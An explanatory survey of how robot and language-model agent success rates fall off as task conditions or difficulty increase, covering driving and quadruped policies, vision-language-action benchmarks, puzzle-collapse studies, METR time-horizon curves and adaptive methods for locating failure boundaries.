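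The best setting by the looser score was a reverse speed of 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 105 degrees, where 54.2% of trials passed. All 96 trials at that setting failed the stricter test. The policy never finished the manoeuvre itself, as the car typically turned about 158 degrees under its control and coasted through the rest afterwards.

### How sharp the stunt-driving failures are

The fall from 90.11% to 16.9% may not be a cliff, because it compares one set of conditions with an average that depends on what the grid contains. A quarter of the trials used the 0.5-second wait, which always failed, and half used threshold combinations that never passed. The best combination passed in 54 of its 96 trials. All 24 of its trials with the 0.5-second wait failed, so it passed in 75% of the other 72, which is a much smaller drop from 90.11%.

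The two thresholds are also part of the policy's schedule, so changing them produces a different policy, much as retraining would. The results show how well the manoeuvre tolerates a mistimed switch, but not how one frozen policy responds to the road.

The grid is too coarse to measure how wide the transitions are. With a heading threshold of 90 or 105 degrees, the pass rate was zero at 6 m/s, at least 37.5% at 10 m/s and zero again at 14 m/s. The working range is therefore less than 8 m/s wide, but each edge could be abrupt or spread over most of the 4 m/s between tested speeds. The wait has the same problem, because no values between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds were tested.

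The sweep ran each grid point only once, so it can't give a success rate for any single point. Time of day and running time after the turn made almost no difference (16.8% of trials passed by day and 17.0% at night), so the six combinations of these two parameters are near-repeats. Grouping them partly solves the problem by giving 192 distinct conditions with six runs each. The first section's test needs at least six runs to detect a cliff, and these count as six only if they vary independently. If the simulator is close to deterministic, the other five runs add no information to the first.

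### Two turns in a real car

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then performed two J-turns in a parking lot with an instrumented Mini Cooper. They drove at about 6 m/s, a speed at which the simulation predicted that the turn could succeed. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees and stayed stable both times. The second turn was within the 10-degree tolerance by only 0.7 degrees.

With two successes in two attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. The trials also could not confirm any of the predicted failures, because the team avoided the conditions where it expected them.

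Tests with the real car did expose a fault in the simulator. The simulated car rolled only about a tenth as much as the real one, although its peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s² in the trials that passed, against 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² in the real trials. The real car turned more gently because it was moving more slowly, but harder cornering should produce more roll, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. If the failures after a 0.5-second wait do come from the suspension, they depend on a part of the simulator that may be modeled wrongly.

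### Survival curves under pushes

Banuş and colleagues ran 100 episodes per policy at each push strength and direction, so their quadruped tests come much closer to a true response curve. Each push instantly changed the robot's velocity by 0.5 to 5.0 m/s. Every policy survived every push up to 2.0 m/s. Survival fell to 50% at 4.19 m/s for leftward pushes and 3.80 m/s for rightward ones. For backward pushes, it was still 70.3% at 5.0 m/s, the strongest push in these tests. A longer test on a reference policy of the same design put the threshold for backward pushes at 5.15 m/s.

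A pooled score can hide opposite changes in the thresholds for different push directions. When Banuş and colleagues retrained the controller without learned adjustments to foot placement, average survival over the grid fell from 77.4% to 66.6%. The leftward threshold fell by 1.19 m/s, but the downward threshold rose by 0.31 m/s. The pooled score also depends on the choice of grid, and adding ten columns of weak pushes would raise it without any change in the robot.

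A conventional controller based on a physical model had thresholds of only 2.26 m/s to the left and 1.96 m/s to the right. But the learned policies had trained against pushes in the same six directions, and Banuş and colleagues warn that a policy's robustness depends heavily on the disturbances it trained on. Survival also means only that the robot did not fall within 5.5 seconds, so a robot that staggers off in the wrong direction still counts as surviving.

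Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, trained policies for four simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to walking as a humanoid. They then froze the policies and changed properties such as pole length, joint damping and friction one at a time. The policies failed completely in many cases.

Most of the paper's other curves come from retraining. For example, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained a new agent for each delay they tested, up to 20 time steps, so the results provide little evidence about when a policy trained without a delay would start to oscillate.

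### Robot policies that follow written instructions

The robot policies in the quantisation tests above are vision-language-action models. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. In the standard test, objects start almost exactly where they did in training, and many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved objects away from their training positions. Two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the objects were moved more than 0.2 simulator distance units. The stronger π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. The arms often reached for where the object had been in training, even when the researchers removed it, swapped it for a can of soup, or replaced the instruction with random letters.

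Memorised movements would explain why the edge is so sharp. A gripper that always closes in the same place can catch an object only if the object is still between its fingers. Changing the task, for instance by naming a different target, also caused near-total failure. This failure has no transition width because the tasks do not lie on a scale.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and variants under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for three of them.

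| Model | Standard test | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 92.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 80.0% |

Changes to camera position and starting pose lowered scores the most, and changes to backgrounds lowered them much less. But each score pools changes of very different sizes. For example, the camera's distance grew by anywhere from 1% to 100%. A score of 59.7% could mean that the model always succeeds under small changes and never under large ones, or that it succeeds about 60% of the time under changes of every size.

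Fei and colleagues also sorted the test tasks into five difficulty levels, but these levels cannot measure how sharply performance falls with a physical change. According to *See What Matters* (2026), a task's level depends on how many of four reference models completed it. If all four succeed at level 1 and none at level 5, their average success must fall by 25 percentage points per level, regardless of how sensitive they are to the physical change.

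Newer models have different weak points. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with new starting poses but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model with no extra training for these changes scored 94.9% under new lighting, 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with new starting poses. So the weakness to starting poses that Fei and colleagues found is not inherent to this type of policy.

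### Which losses are sudden and which are gradual

To show how sharply performance drops, a test must increase one kind of change in steps. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports success rates at five levels of visual corruption, with each rate based on 600 attempts.

| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
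| OpenVLA | 76.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 6.8% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.3% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 1.3% |
| UniVLA | 96.2% | 95.7% | 69.7% | 11.0% | 0% |

Between levels 2 and 3, OpenVLA lost 61.5 percentage points and UniVLA lost 58.7. Both falls easily pass the first section's test. OpenVLA-OFT's largest fall, 30.7 points, does not pass it. But level numbers are not physical quantities, so the two steep falls are cliffs only if levels 2 and 3 are close together compared with the variation a robot would meet in use.

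*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models against 22 kinds of change at three strengths, with 200 episodes per model at each strength. The next table shows what share of its normal success each model kept.

| Change | Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |
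| Competing text in the instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | near 0% | near 0% |

Blur steadily reduced the success of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 until both failed completely. TBD-VLA lost about a third of its success under mild blur and no more after that, so its whole loss occurred somewhere between no blur and the mildest blur tested. Competing text almost eliminated the success of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA even at the mildest setting, while the other five models kept 60% to 73%. Losing the signals that report the arm's position reduced three models' success to between 0.5% and 7.0% at the strongest setting, while the other four models stayed roughly stable.

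The collapse under competing text is hard to reconcile with another result from Fei and colleagues. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one, which suggests that it was ignoring the text. If so, extra words should not make it fail. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest looking at how the instructions were formatted, as well as at attention and training coverage.

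### Changes that arrive together

A robot in use may face a shifted camera, dim light and a sluggish motor at once. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested whether a policy's results under separate changes predict its result when they are combined. They varied the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motor accuracy and wording of the instruction. For each of 400 starting situations, they tested six policies under each change alone and then under all six changes together, using the same values.

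They also related the strength of most changes to physical units. For example, the three levels of motor error made the hand miss its intended path by about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres. A sweep on such a scale can give the width of a transition in units an engineer can interpret.

In some situations, a policy succeeded under each of the six changes separately but failed when they were combined. For one policy, VLA-JEPA, these situations made up 75% of the failures under the combined changes at the mildest level. In other situations, a policy failed under at least one separate change but succeeded under all six together. These two effects can cancel out in the overall failure rates. In one case, 29.0% of situations changed outcome, although the difference between the separate and combined failure rates was not statistically detectable.

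Chance can account for part of this. Suppose a policy fails 5% of its runs at random, whatever the conditions. It will pass all six separate tests in 74% of situations and the combined test in 95%. In about 25% of situations, it will fail at least one separate test but pass the combined one, so the combination will appear to rescue it. In about 4%, it will pass all six separate tests but fail the combined one, so the combination will appear to cause the failure. These cases will make up 74% of the combined failures, almost the same share as VLA-JEPA's. A high share is therefore not enough to show that the changes interact, and many of the apparent rescues could also be chance. Sawada and Kasahara reran the policies with random behaviour and found similar rates, but purely random failures would also produce similar rates.

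### Training on varied conditions

The obvious remedy, varying the conditions during training, helps with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under varied conditions. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The demonstrations came from the same automated system as the test tasks, so these gains apply to kinds of change covered in training.

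Such averages can show that an operating envelope has widened, but not whether success now falls more gradually at its edge. An average over the whole curve depends on where the boundary lies and hardly at all on how steep it is. For example, policies A and B from the first section both reach 50% success at a friction of 0.30, and both would average 50% over frictions from 0 to 0.60, although one has a steep boundary and the other a gradual one.

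Wider variation during training also slowed learning on all four tasks that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested. For one task, they drew a new pole length for every training episode, first from 0.9 to 1.1 times the normal length and eventually from 0.3 to 3 times. They made similar changes to the robots' bodies in the other three. Because they scored the agents on the same range they trained on, the experiment does not show how far the envelope of a finished policy grew.

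The gains can extend beyond the training range. Banuş and colleagues trained their policies on pushes of up to 3 m/s, and the policies' sideways and backward thresholds are all higher than that. It is unclear how much of this came from training with pushes, because there is no matched policy trained without them.

Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the edge itself in *Where Success Breaks*. They ran vision-language-action policies in a simulated copy of the workspace, identified the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong, and trained the policies to avoid the actions that led to the failure. On three tasks with a real arm, the success rate of π0.5 under unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds and object positions rose from 41.1% to 72.2%, measured across 90 attempts.

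Chen, Cao and Shou located the boundary by resetting the simulator to successive moments in failed attempts and letting the policy try again 16 to 32 times from each one. The policy could usually recover from early moments but not from later ones, and they placed the boundary where its chance of recovery fell below 50%. After the training, attempts crossed this boundary 31 time steps later than before. The chance of recovery rose by 21.3 percentage points near the old boundary but by only 3.8 points deep inside the failure region. They conclude that the training moved the boundary rather than improving the policy evenly.

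The numbers fit a curve that shifts sideways without changing shape. On a logistic curve, the shift that raises 50% to 71% raises 3% only to about 7%. However, this boundary separates moments within an attempt, not values of friction or camera angle. To learn whether varied training also makes a boundary in friction or camera angle more gradual, researchers would have to measure the 90%, 50% and 10% points of the same response curve before and after the training.

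## Task-difficulty sweeps of language-model agents

Testers of language-model agents make the task harder in steps rather than varying a physical parameter such as friction, because the agents work through text and software tools. For an agent that tidies a simulated house, the environment parameters can include the number of objects to keep track of, the number of dependencies between steps (the agent must find a key before it can open a cupboard), and the number of chores.

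In these sweeps, success often collapses within a few increases in puzzle size, but it declines slowly on large mixed collections of software tasks as the tasks lengthen from minutes to many hours.

### Objects to track and dependencies between them

Song and Cai built three simulated environments in which they could vary state size and state dependency separately. State size is the amount the agent must keep track of, and state dependency is the number of conditions that tie each step to the current state of the world. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves items between rooms and containers in a required order, and state size is the total number of rooms, containers and items. In GraphNav, the agent finds its way through rooms whose doors need keys or switches. In ToolDAG, it calls software tools, some of which need the output of others.

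The grid combined state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Each of the 16 cells had 100 runs of up to 40 steps. The main model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. At every step, the agent called the model once to choose an action, once to update a written record of the world, and once to check the action for errors, though this check could not stop the action.

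In StatefulPuzzle, Haiku succeeded in every run at a state size of 5 and in none at 20 or 40. At size 10, its success rate fell as dependencies increased. In GraphNav, success depended on size and dependency together, so the boundary between success and failure ran diagonally across the grid. In ToolDAG, extra dependencies lowered the success rate even at size 5. Song and Cai ran the same grids with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which succeeded at somewhat larger sizes before it also failed.

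They then scanned state size in finer steps, with dependency at its lowest level, to locate the boundary for four models.

| Model | State size at the boundary |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18.94 |
| GPT-4o | 15.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.04 |
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |

Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later. The four models they tested support this poorly, since GPT-4o and its smaller, cheaper version, GPT-4o mini, both reached it later than Haiku, which is more than a year newer. The width of the transition is also less certain than its position. The main grid shows that Haiku's entire drop in performance lies between sizes 5 and 20, but not how much of that interval the drop covers.

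### The record of the world fails first

The agent's written record had a fixed format, so Song and Cai could compare it with the simulator's true state after every step. They counted the record as failed once its average agreement with the true state over a short window of steps dropped below half. They also noted the first action that broke the rules.

Across the three environments and two models, the record failed before the agent took an invalid action in 71% to 78% of the failed runs analysed. Both failures occurred in the same step in 22% to 26% of these runs, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The record failed a median of two steps before the invalid action for every combination of environment and model.

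Within a run, the record became steadily less accurate. For Haiku in StatefulPuzzle, average agreement with the truth fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 68%, 51% and finally 39%. Song and Cai argue that accumulating errors should make success decline smoothly as tasks get harder, while a limit on how much the agent can track should produce a cliff. But errors were clearly accumulating within these runs, and accumulated errors can also make success drop steeply if the risk per step rises fast enough with difficulty.

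An operator would find the two-step warning hard to use because, outside a simulator, there is no true state to compare with the record. The statistics also cover only failed runs, so they do not show how often the record goes wrong in a run that later recovers.

### How far these results reach

The models were small or old, and all ran inside the same three-call design. A different memory format or a stronger model might move the boundary a long way. Song and Cai present each boundary position as a property of the combination of model and agent.

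They also chose the main environment partly for its steepness. In a pilot with ten runs per level, an environment qualified only if success changed steadily with dependency, two models showed the same trend, and each model had a drop of at least 20 percentage points (two runs) between neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle qualified. This selection makes it a poor guide to how common cliffs are. The bias is limited, because the pilot varied dependency while the largest drop in StatefulPuzzle came with state size, and because the other two environments also went from high success to complete failure.

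If larger puzzles need more steps, the 40-step limit may leave no room for mistakes on some of them, or make them impossible to finish. The invalid actions show that agents also made errors unrelated to the limit, but sweeping puzzle size at several step limits would separate the effect of the limit from that of these errors.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) is the best-known report of a collapse on puzzles. It tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, on four puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the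 number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. With 25 attempts at each size, accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less working, even though they were mostly well below their output limits. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

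Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the full solution for 13 disks does not fit into the 64,000 tokens the models had. In one replication, a model's output stopped partway through the list of moves, with a note that the answer would otherwise be too long. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models necessarily scored zero on those puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the unsolvable cases.

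Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper in response, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The collapse remained because it had occurred on smaller puzzles. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the token limit. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, but the typical failure at eight disks was a wrong move at around the 40th, not a shortened answer. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. The criticism therefore rules out the results for the largest puzzles but leaves the difficulty at which models collapse roughly unchanged.

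In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and almost all the answers were correct. The program is equally long for 5 disks and for 15, so the number of disks no longer measures difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide the reasoning they wanted to study. For an agent in use, though, the relevant boundary is the one it has with its tools, and a model allowed to write code might have no boundary on this puzzle in the range tested.

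Sampling temperature can also move the boundary. On a block-stacking puzzle, DeepSeek-R1's performance collapsed at 4 blocks when the temperature was zero, meaning the model always picked the most probable next token, but not until 30 blocks with ordinary random sampling.

### Why one more disk looks like a cliff

Each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves required, so plotting performance against the number of disks is like plotting it against the logarithm of solution length. Performance that declines gradually as the number of moves grows can therefore appear to drop abruptly on such a plot.

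Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a mechanism. Language models use attention to pick out the relevant earlier tokens, and small errors in attention add up over a long text. In their theory, the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length c of the task, a noise rate r, and a number q that counts the directions in which an error can push the answer. For q = 2, the formula reduces to

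accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

The next table applies it to Tower of Hanoi with an illustrative value of r = 0.0001. For comparison, the third column shows the results for a constant, independent risk of error on each move, set so that both curves reach 50% at 120 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Success with independent errors | Success with accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 84% | 100% |
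| 6 | 63 | 70% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 48% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 23% | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 5% | 4% |

When noise accumulates, success falls by 46 percentage points between six and seven disks, although no particular move is special. Success drops from 90% to 10% as the number of moves increases 4.7-fold, which takes only about 2.2 more disks.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, usually with 200 samples at each length. For Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a simple algorithm, labelled the disks in random order to rule out memorised answers, and asked for the first c moves of a 10-disk solution. Accuracy still collapsed at large c, and the formula fitted the results well. They conclude that the models were making small random errors rather than failing to reason. Shojaee and colleagues had found a similar result, that models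 did not benefit from a supplied algorithm, but took it as a sign of a deeper weakness in following logical steps.

The noise theory failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt imposed one method, the formula worked again. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle but got through more than 100 moves on a 10-disk one. A theory based only on the number of moves so far would not predict this difference.

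### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues repeated three of the Apple puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and added six others, such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Accuracy was high on easy versions but dropped, often by more than 50%, past a difficulty level that varied by puzzle. Improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. Newer models have since overtaken all those tested, so the results show that the pattern persisted beyond the 2025 models, but not where the boundaries are now.

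Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest. Any falling curve that isn't a straight line has a steepest point, so this definition finds a threshold even in a gradual decline. They also expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to fail gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. The table above gives reason to doubt this expectation, because a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips can also fail abruptly when each added level of difficulty doubles the number of steps.

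### Success against task length

Most evidence for a gradual decline comes from METR, which tests agents on 228 software tasks that take skilled humans anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. It fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success falls from 90% to 10% as tasks become 81^(1/β) times as long. METR originally found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies that tasks must become roughly 80 to 300 times as long for success to fall from 90% to 10%.

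Later fits look even flatter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. By the same formula, its success rate would fall from 90% to 10% as task length increased more than a thousandfold.

Some of this flatness comes from the fitting method. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallow. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. This narrows the 90%-to-10% range to about a hundredfold. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that only 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so some tasks are plotted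 at the wrong length.

The current tasks are almost too short to measure the latest models. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. For such a model, much of the falling part of the curve lies beyond the longest tasks, so the fit provides little information about how steep it is.

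Even where there is no cliff, difficulty for AI rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models with a curve that could bend. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Improving a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already reported a jump in success at about one minute, but one collection of tasks also ends and another begins at that length.

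### Critics of the constant hazard rate

Ord's constant-hazard model, in which the risk of failure is the same for each minute a task would take a human, predicts that success falls from 90% to 10% over a 22-fold increase in task length. This decline is gradual, but still much steeper than in METR's fits.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. The risk is constant if k = 1 and declines if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the success rate falls from 90% to 10% when tasks become 170 times longer, which is close to METR's estimates. Because of this result, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

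The data are not enough to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic for another seven. The two curves are close between 20% and 80% success but differ at the extremes. Ord notes that the longest task an agent can do with 99% reliability is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* drops the idea of risk per minute and instead treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. An agent with a rating of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β = 1. On this view, long tasks are harder for reasons other than having more steps where the agent can fail.

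### Steep boundaries inside a smooth average

Success can fall sharply on one puzzle but smoothly over many tasks, because the smooth curve can be an average of sharp ones. Suppose an agent does ten kinds of work, and in each it always succeeds below a certain task length and always fails above it. These cliffs lie at 4 minutes, 8 minutes, 16 minutes and so on, doubling up to 2,048 minutes (about 34 hours). If a test set contains all ten kinds equally at every length, average success falls by 10 percentage points with each doubling, from 90% at 4 minutes to 10% at 1,024 minutes. The average therefore declines gradually over a 256-fold range of task lengths, although no single kind of work does.

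METR's repeated attempts suggest that something like this is happening. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across the whole data set. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, either all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the model and the task's length.

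The declining risk in Hamilton's fits may therefore come from mixing easy and hard tasks rather than from agents recovering better as a task goes on. Ord raised this possibility in his original paper.

The mix of tasks greatly affects the estimated horizons. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. According to a comment on that post, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon of one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, at about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but at 5 minutes when it included the spread in difficulty. METR's own estimate was 42 minutes.

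These results do not prove that an agent's success rate drops sharply at some length for each kind of software task. METR's tasks differ in more than length, and an agent may fail a particular task every time because it lacks one piece of knowledge, however long the task is. To test for a cliff, researchers would have to lengthen one kind of task in small steps and run the agent many times at each length, as Song and Cai did with state size.

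An agent with a 50% average success rate may have an even chance on every task, or it may always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. Retries help only in the first case, where five independent attempts at a task produce at least one success 97% of the time. In the second case, five attempts per task still solve only half the tasks.

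## Adaptive methods for locating a failure boundary

A sweep runs most of its episodes in conditions where the outcome is easy to predict. If a robot always walks on floors with a friction coefficient above 0.40 and always falls below 0.20, tests outside that range reveal little about the boundary. An adaptive method uses the results so far to choose the next condition to test.

### Bisection along one parameter

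Suppose the four-legged robot walks at a friction of 0.80 and falls at 0.16. Bisection tests the midpoint, 0.48. If the robot walks there, the search continues between 0.16 and 0.48. If it falls, the search continues between 0.48 and 0.80. Each test halves the interval, so six tests shrink its width from 0.64 to 0.01. A grid with the same resolution needs 63 tests between the two endpoints.

For policy A from the first section, whose success rate drops steeply through 50% at 0.30, the search would test 0.48, 0.32, 0.24, 0.28, 0.30 and finally 0.29 or 0.31. But outcomes near the boundary are partly random. At 0.32 the policy falls in 12% of episodes, and a single fall there would send the search into the interval between 0.32 and 0.48, which does not contain the boundary.

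One remedy is to run 13 episodes at each point and follow the majority outcome. If the true success rate is at least 80% or at most 20%, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Six points then take 78 episodes, compared with 819 for the grid. Stopping at each point as soon as one outcome occurs seven times leads to the same decisions and cuts the expected total for policy A to about 50 episodes.

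Bisection works better when the drop is steeper, because the majority is less reliable where the true rate lies between 20% and 80%. This zone reaches only 0.014 to either side of the boundary for policy A, but 0.07 for policy B, whose drop is more gradual. The final estimate should therefore be within about 0.02 of the true boundary for A and 0.075 for B, with at most a 4% chance of a larger error.

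The search finds the boundary's position but not the transition width. To measure the width, an engineer would have to search separately for the points of 90% and 10% success, and these searches take more episodes. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from an 80% one, with the same 1% risk of error, takes about 100 episodes per point.

### When success rises and then falls

Bisection also assumes that the outcome changes only once along the line, which is not true for the stunt-driving policy. With a heading threshold of 90 degrees, 10 m/s was the only tested reverse speed at which the policy ever passed, so a search starting from 6 and 18 m/s would find failure at both ends and could not proceed.

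The search can miss a failure region even when the outcomes at its two ends differ. If the walking robot also fell in a narrow band of frictions around 0.60, its success at 0.48 would make the search discard everything above that value, including the band.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues designed a search that combines bisection with wider exploration:

1. Test every combination of the lowest and highest values of the ordered parameters, in each kind of weather (128 trials).
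2. Where two tested points on the same grid line have different outcomes, test the point halfway between them, and repeat until the disagreement is between neighbours (60 trials).
3. Test points in the middle of the ranges, and bisect around them too (32 trials).
4. Test every neighbour of each successful point (411 trials).

The search repeats the second and fourth steps until they add no new points. To evaluate it, Chandra Shekar and colleagues replayed it on their finished grid of 1,152 trials, looking up each outcome instead of running the simulator again. It stopped after 631 trials. They defined the boundary as the successful points with at least one failed neighbour, and all 195 successes met that definition. The search found 181 of them, or 92.8%, whereas a random sample of 631 points would have included about 107.

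The 14 it missed were in two small islands of success, 12 at a reverse speed of 14 m/s and 2 at 18 m/s, both with a heading threshold of 75 degrees. The search tested 36 points in the part of the grid containing the first island and 32 in the part containing the second, and all of them failed. There are 32 corner combinations with a speed of 18 m/s and a threshold of 75 degrees, so the search tested only corners there and never tried the two intermediate waiting times.

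The search saved less than half of the trials because the grid was coarse and every success was next to a failure. The saving should grow on finer grids, because halving every step in a six-parameter space multiplies the number of grid points by about 64 but the number along a smooth boundary by only about 32. The search also relies on a single trial at each point, so with a more random policy, one chance failure could make it miss a region where the policy mostly succeeds.

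### Level-set estimation

The searches above use each result only to decide where to test next. Level-set estimation fits a statistical model to all the results, so a test at one friction and slope can improve the predictions at others. A level set is the set of conditions at which a function equals a chosen value θ. If the function is the success rate and θ is 50%, the level set is the failure boundary.

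The usual model is a Gaussian process. For every condition x, it gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). It assumes that the scores at two conditions are correlated, less so the farther apart the conditions are. Suppose the model starts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s everywhere, and one exact measurement gives a score of y. At a condition whose correlation with the measured one is ρ, the prediction becomes ρy and the standard deviation becomes s√(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9 the standard deviation falls to 44% of s, but with ρ = 0.3 it only falls to 95%. With more measurements, the prediction is a weighted sum of all the measured scores.

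The search then works as follows:

1. Test a few conditions spread across the whole space.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Rate each candidate condition by how much a test there should reveal about the boundary.
4. Test the candidate with the highest rating, refit the model and repeat.
5. When the budget runs out, draw the boundary where μ(x) = θ.

A common choice for the third step is the "straddle" rule:

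a(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − θ|

The first term is large where the model is uncertain, and the second subtracts the distance between the prediction and the threshold θ. The rating is positive when the 95% interval around the prediction contains θ.

Suppose the robot's engineers must choose between two conditions, with θ = 0.50:

| Condition | Predicted success | σ | 1.96σ | Distance from threshold | Rating |
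|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.32, slope 5° | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| Friction 0.40, slope 15° | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.392 | 0.30 | 0.092 |

The rule chooses the steeper slope because the model's prediction for it is so uncertain, even though the predicted success rate is much further from 0.50. If tests on that slope confirm a rate of 0.80 and reduce σ to 0.05, its rating drops to −0.202, and the search moves to the other condition.

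According to *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (2019), Bryan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2006 and found that the straddle rule beat several alternatives, including testing wherever the variance was highest. Gotovos and colleagues derived theoretical error bounds for a related rule in 2013.

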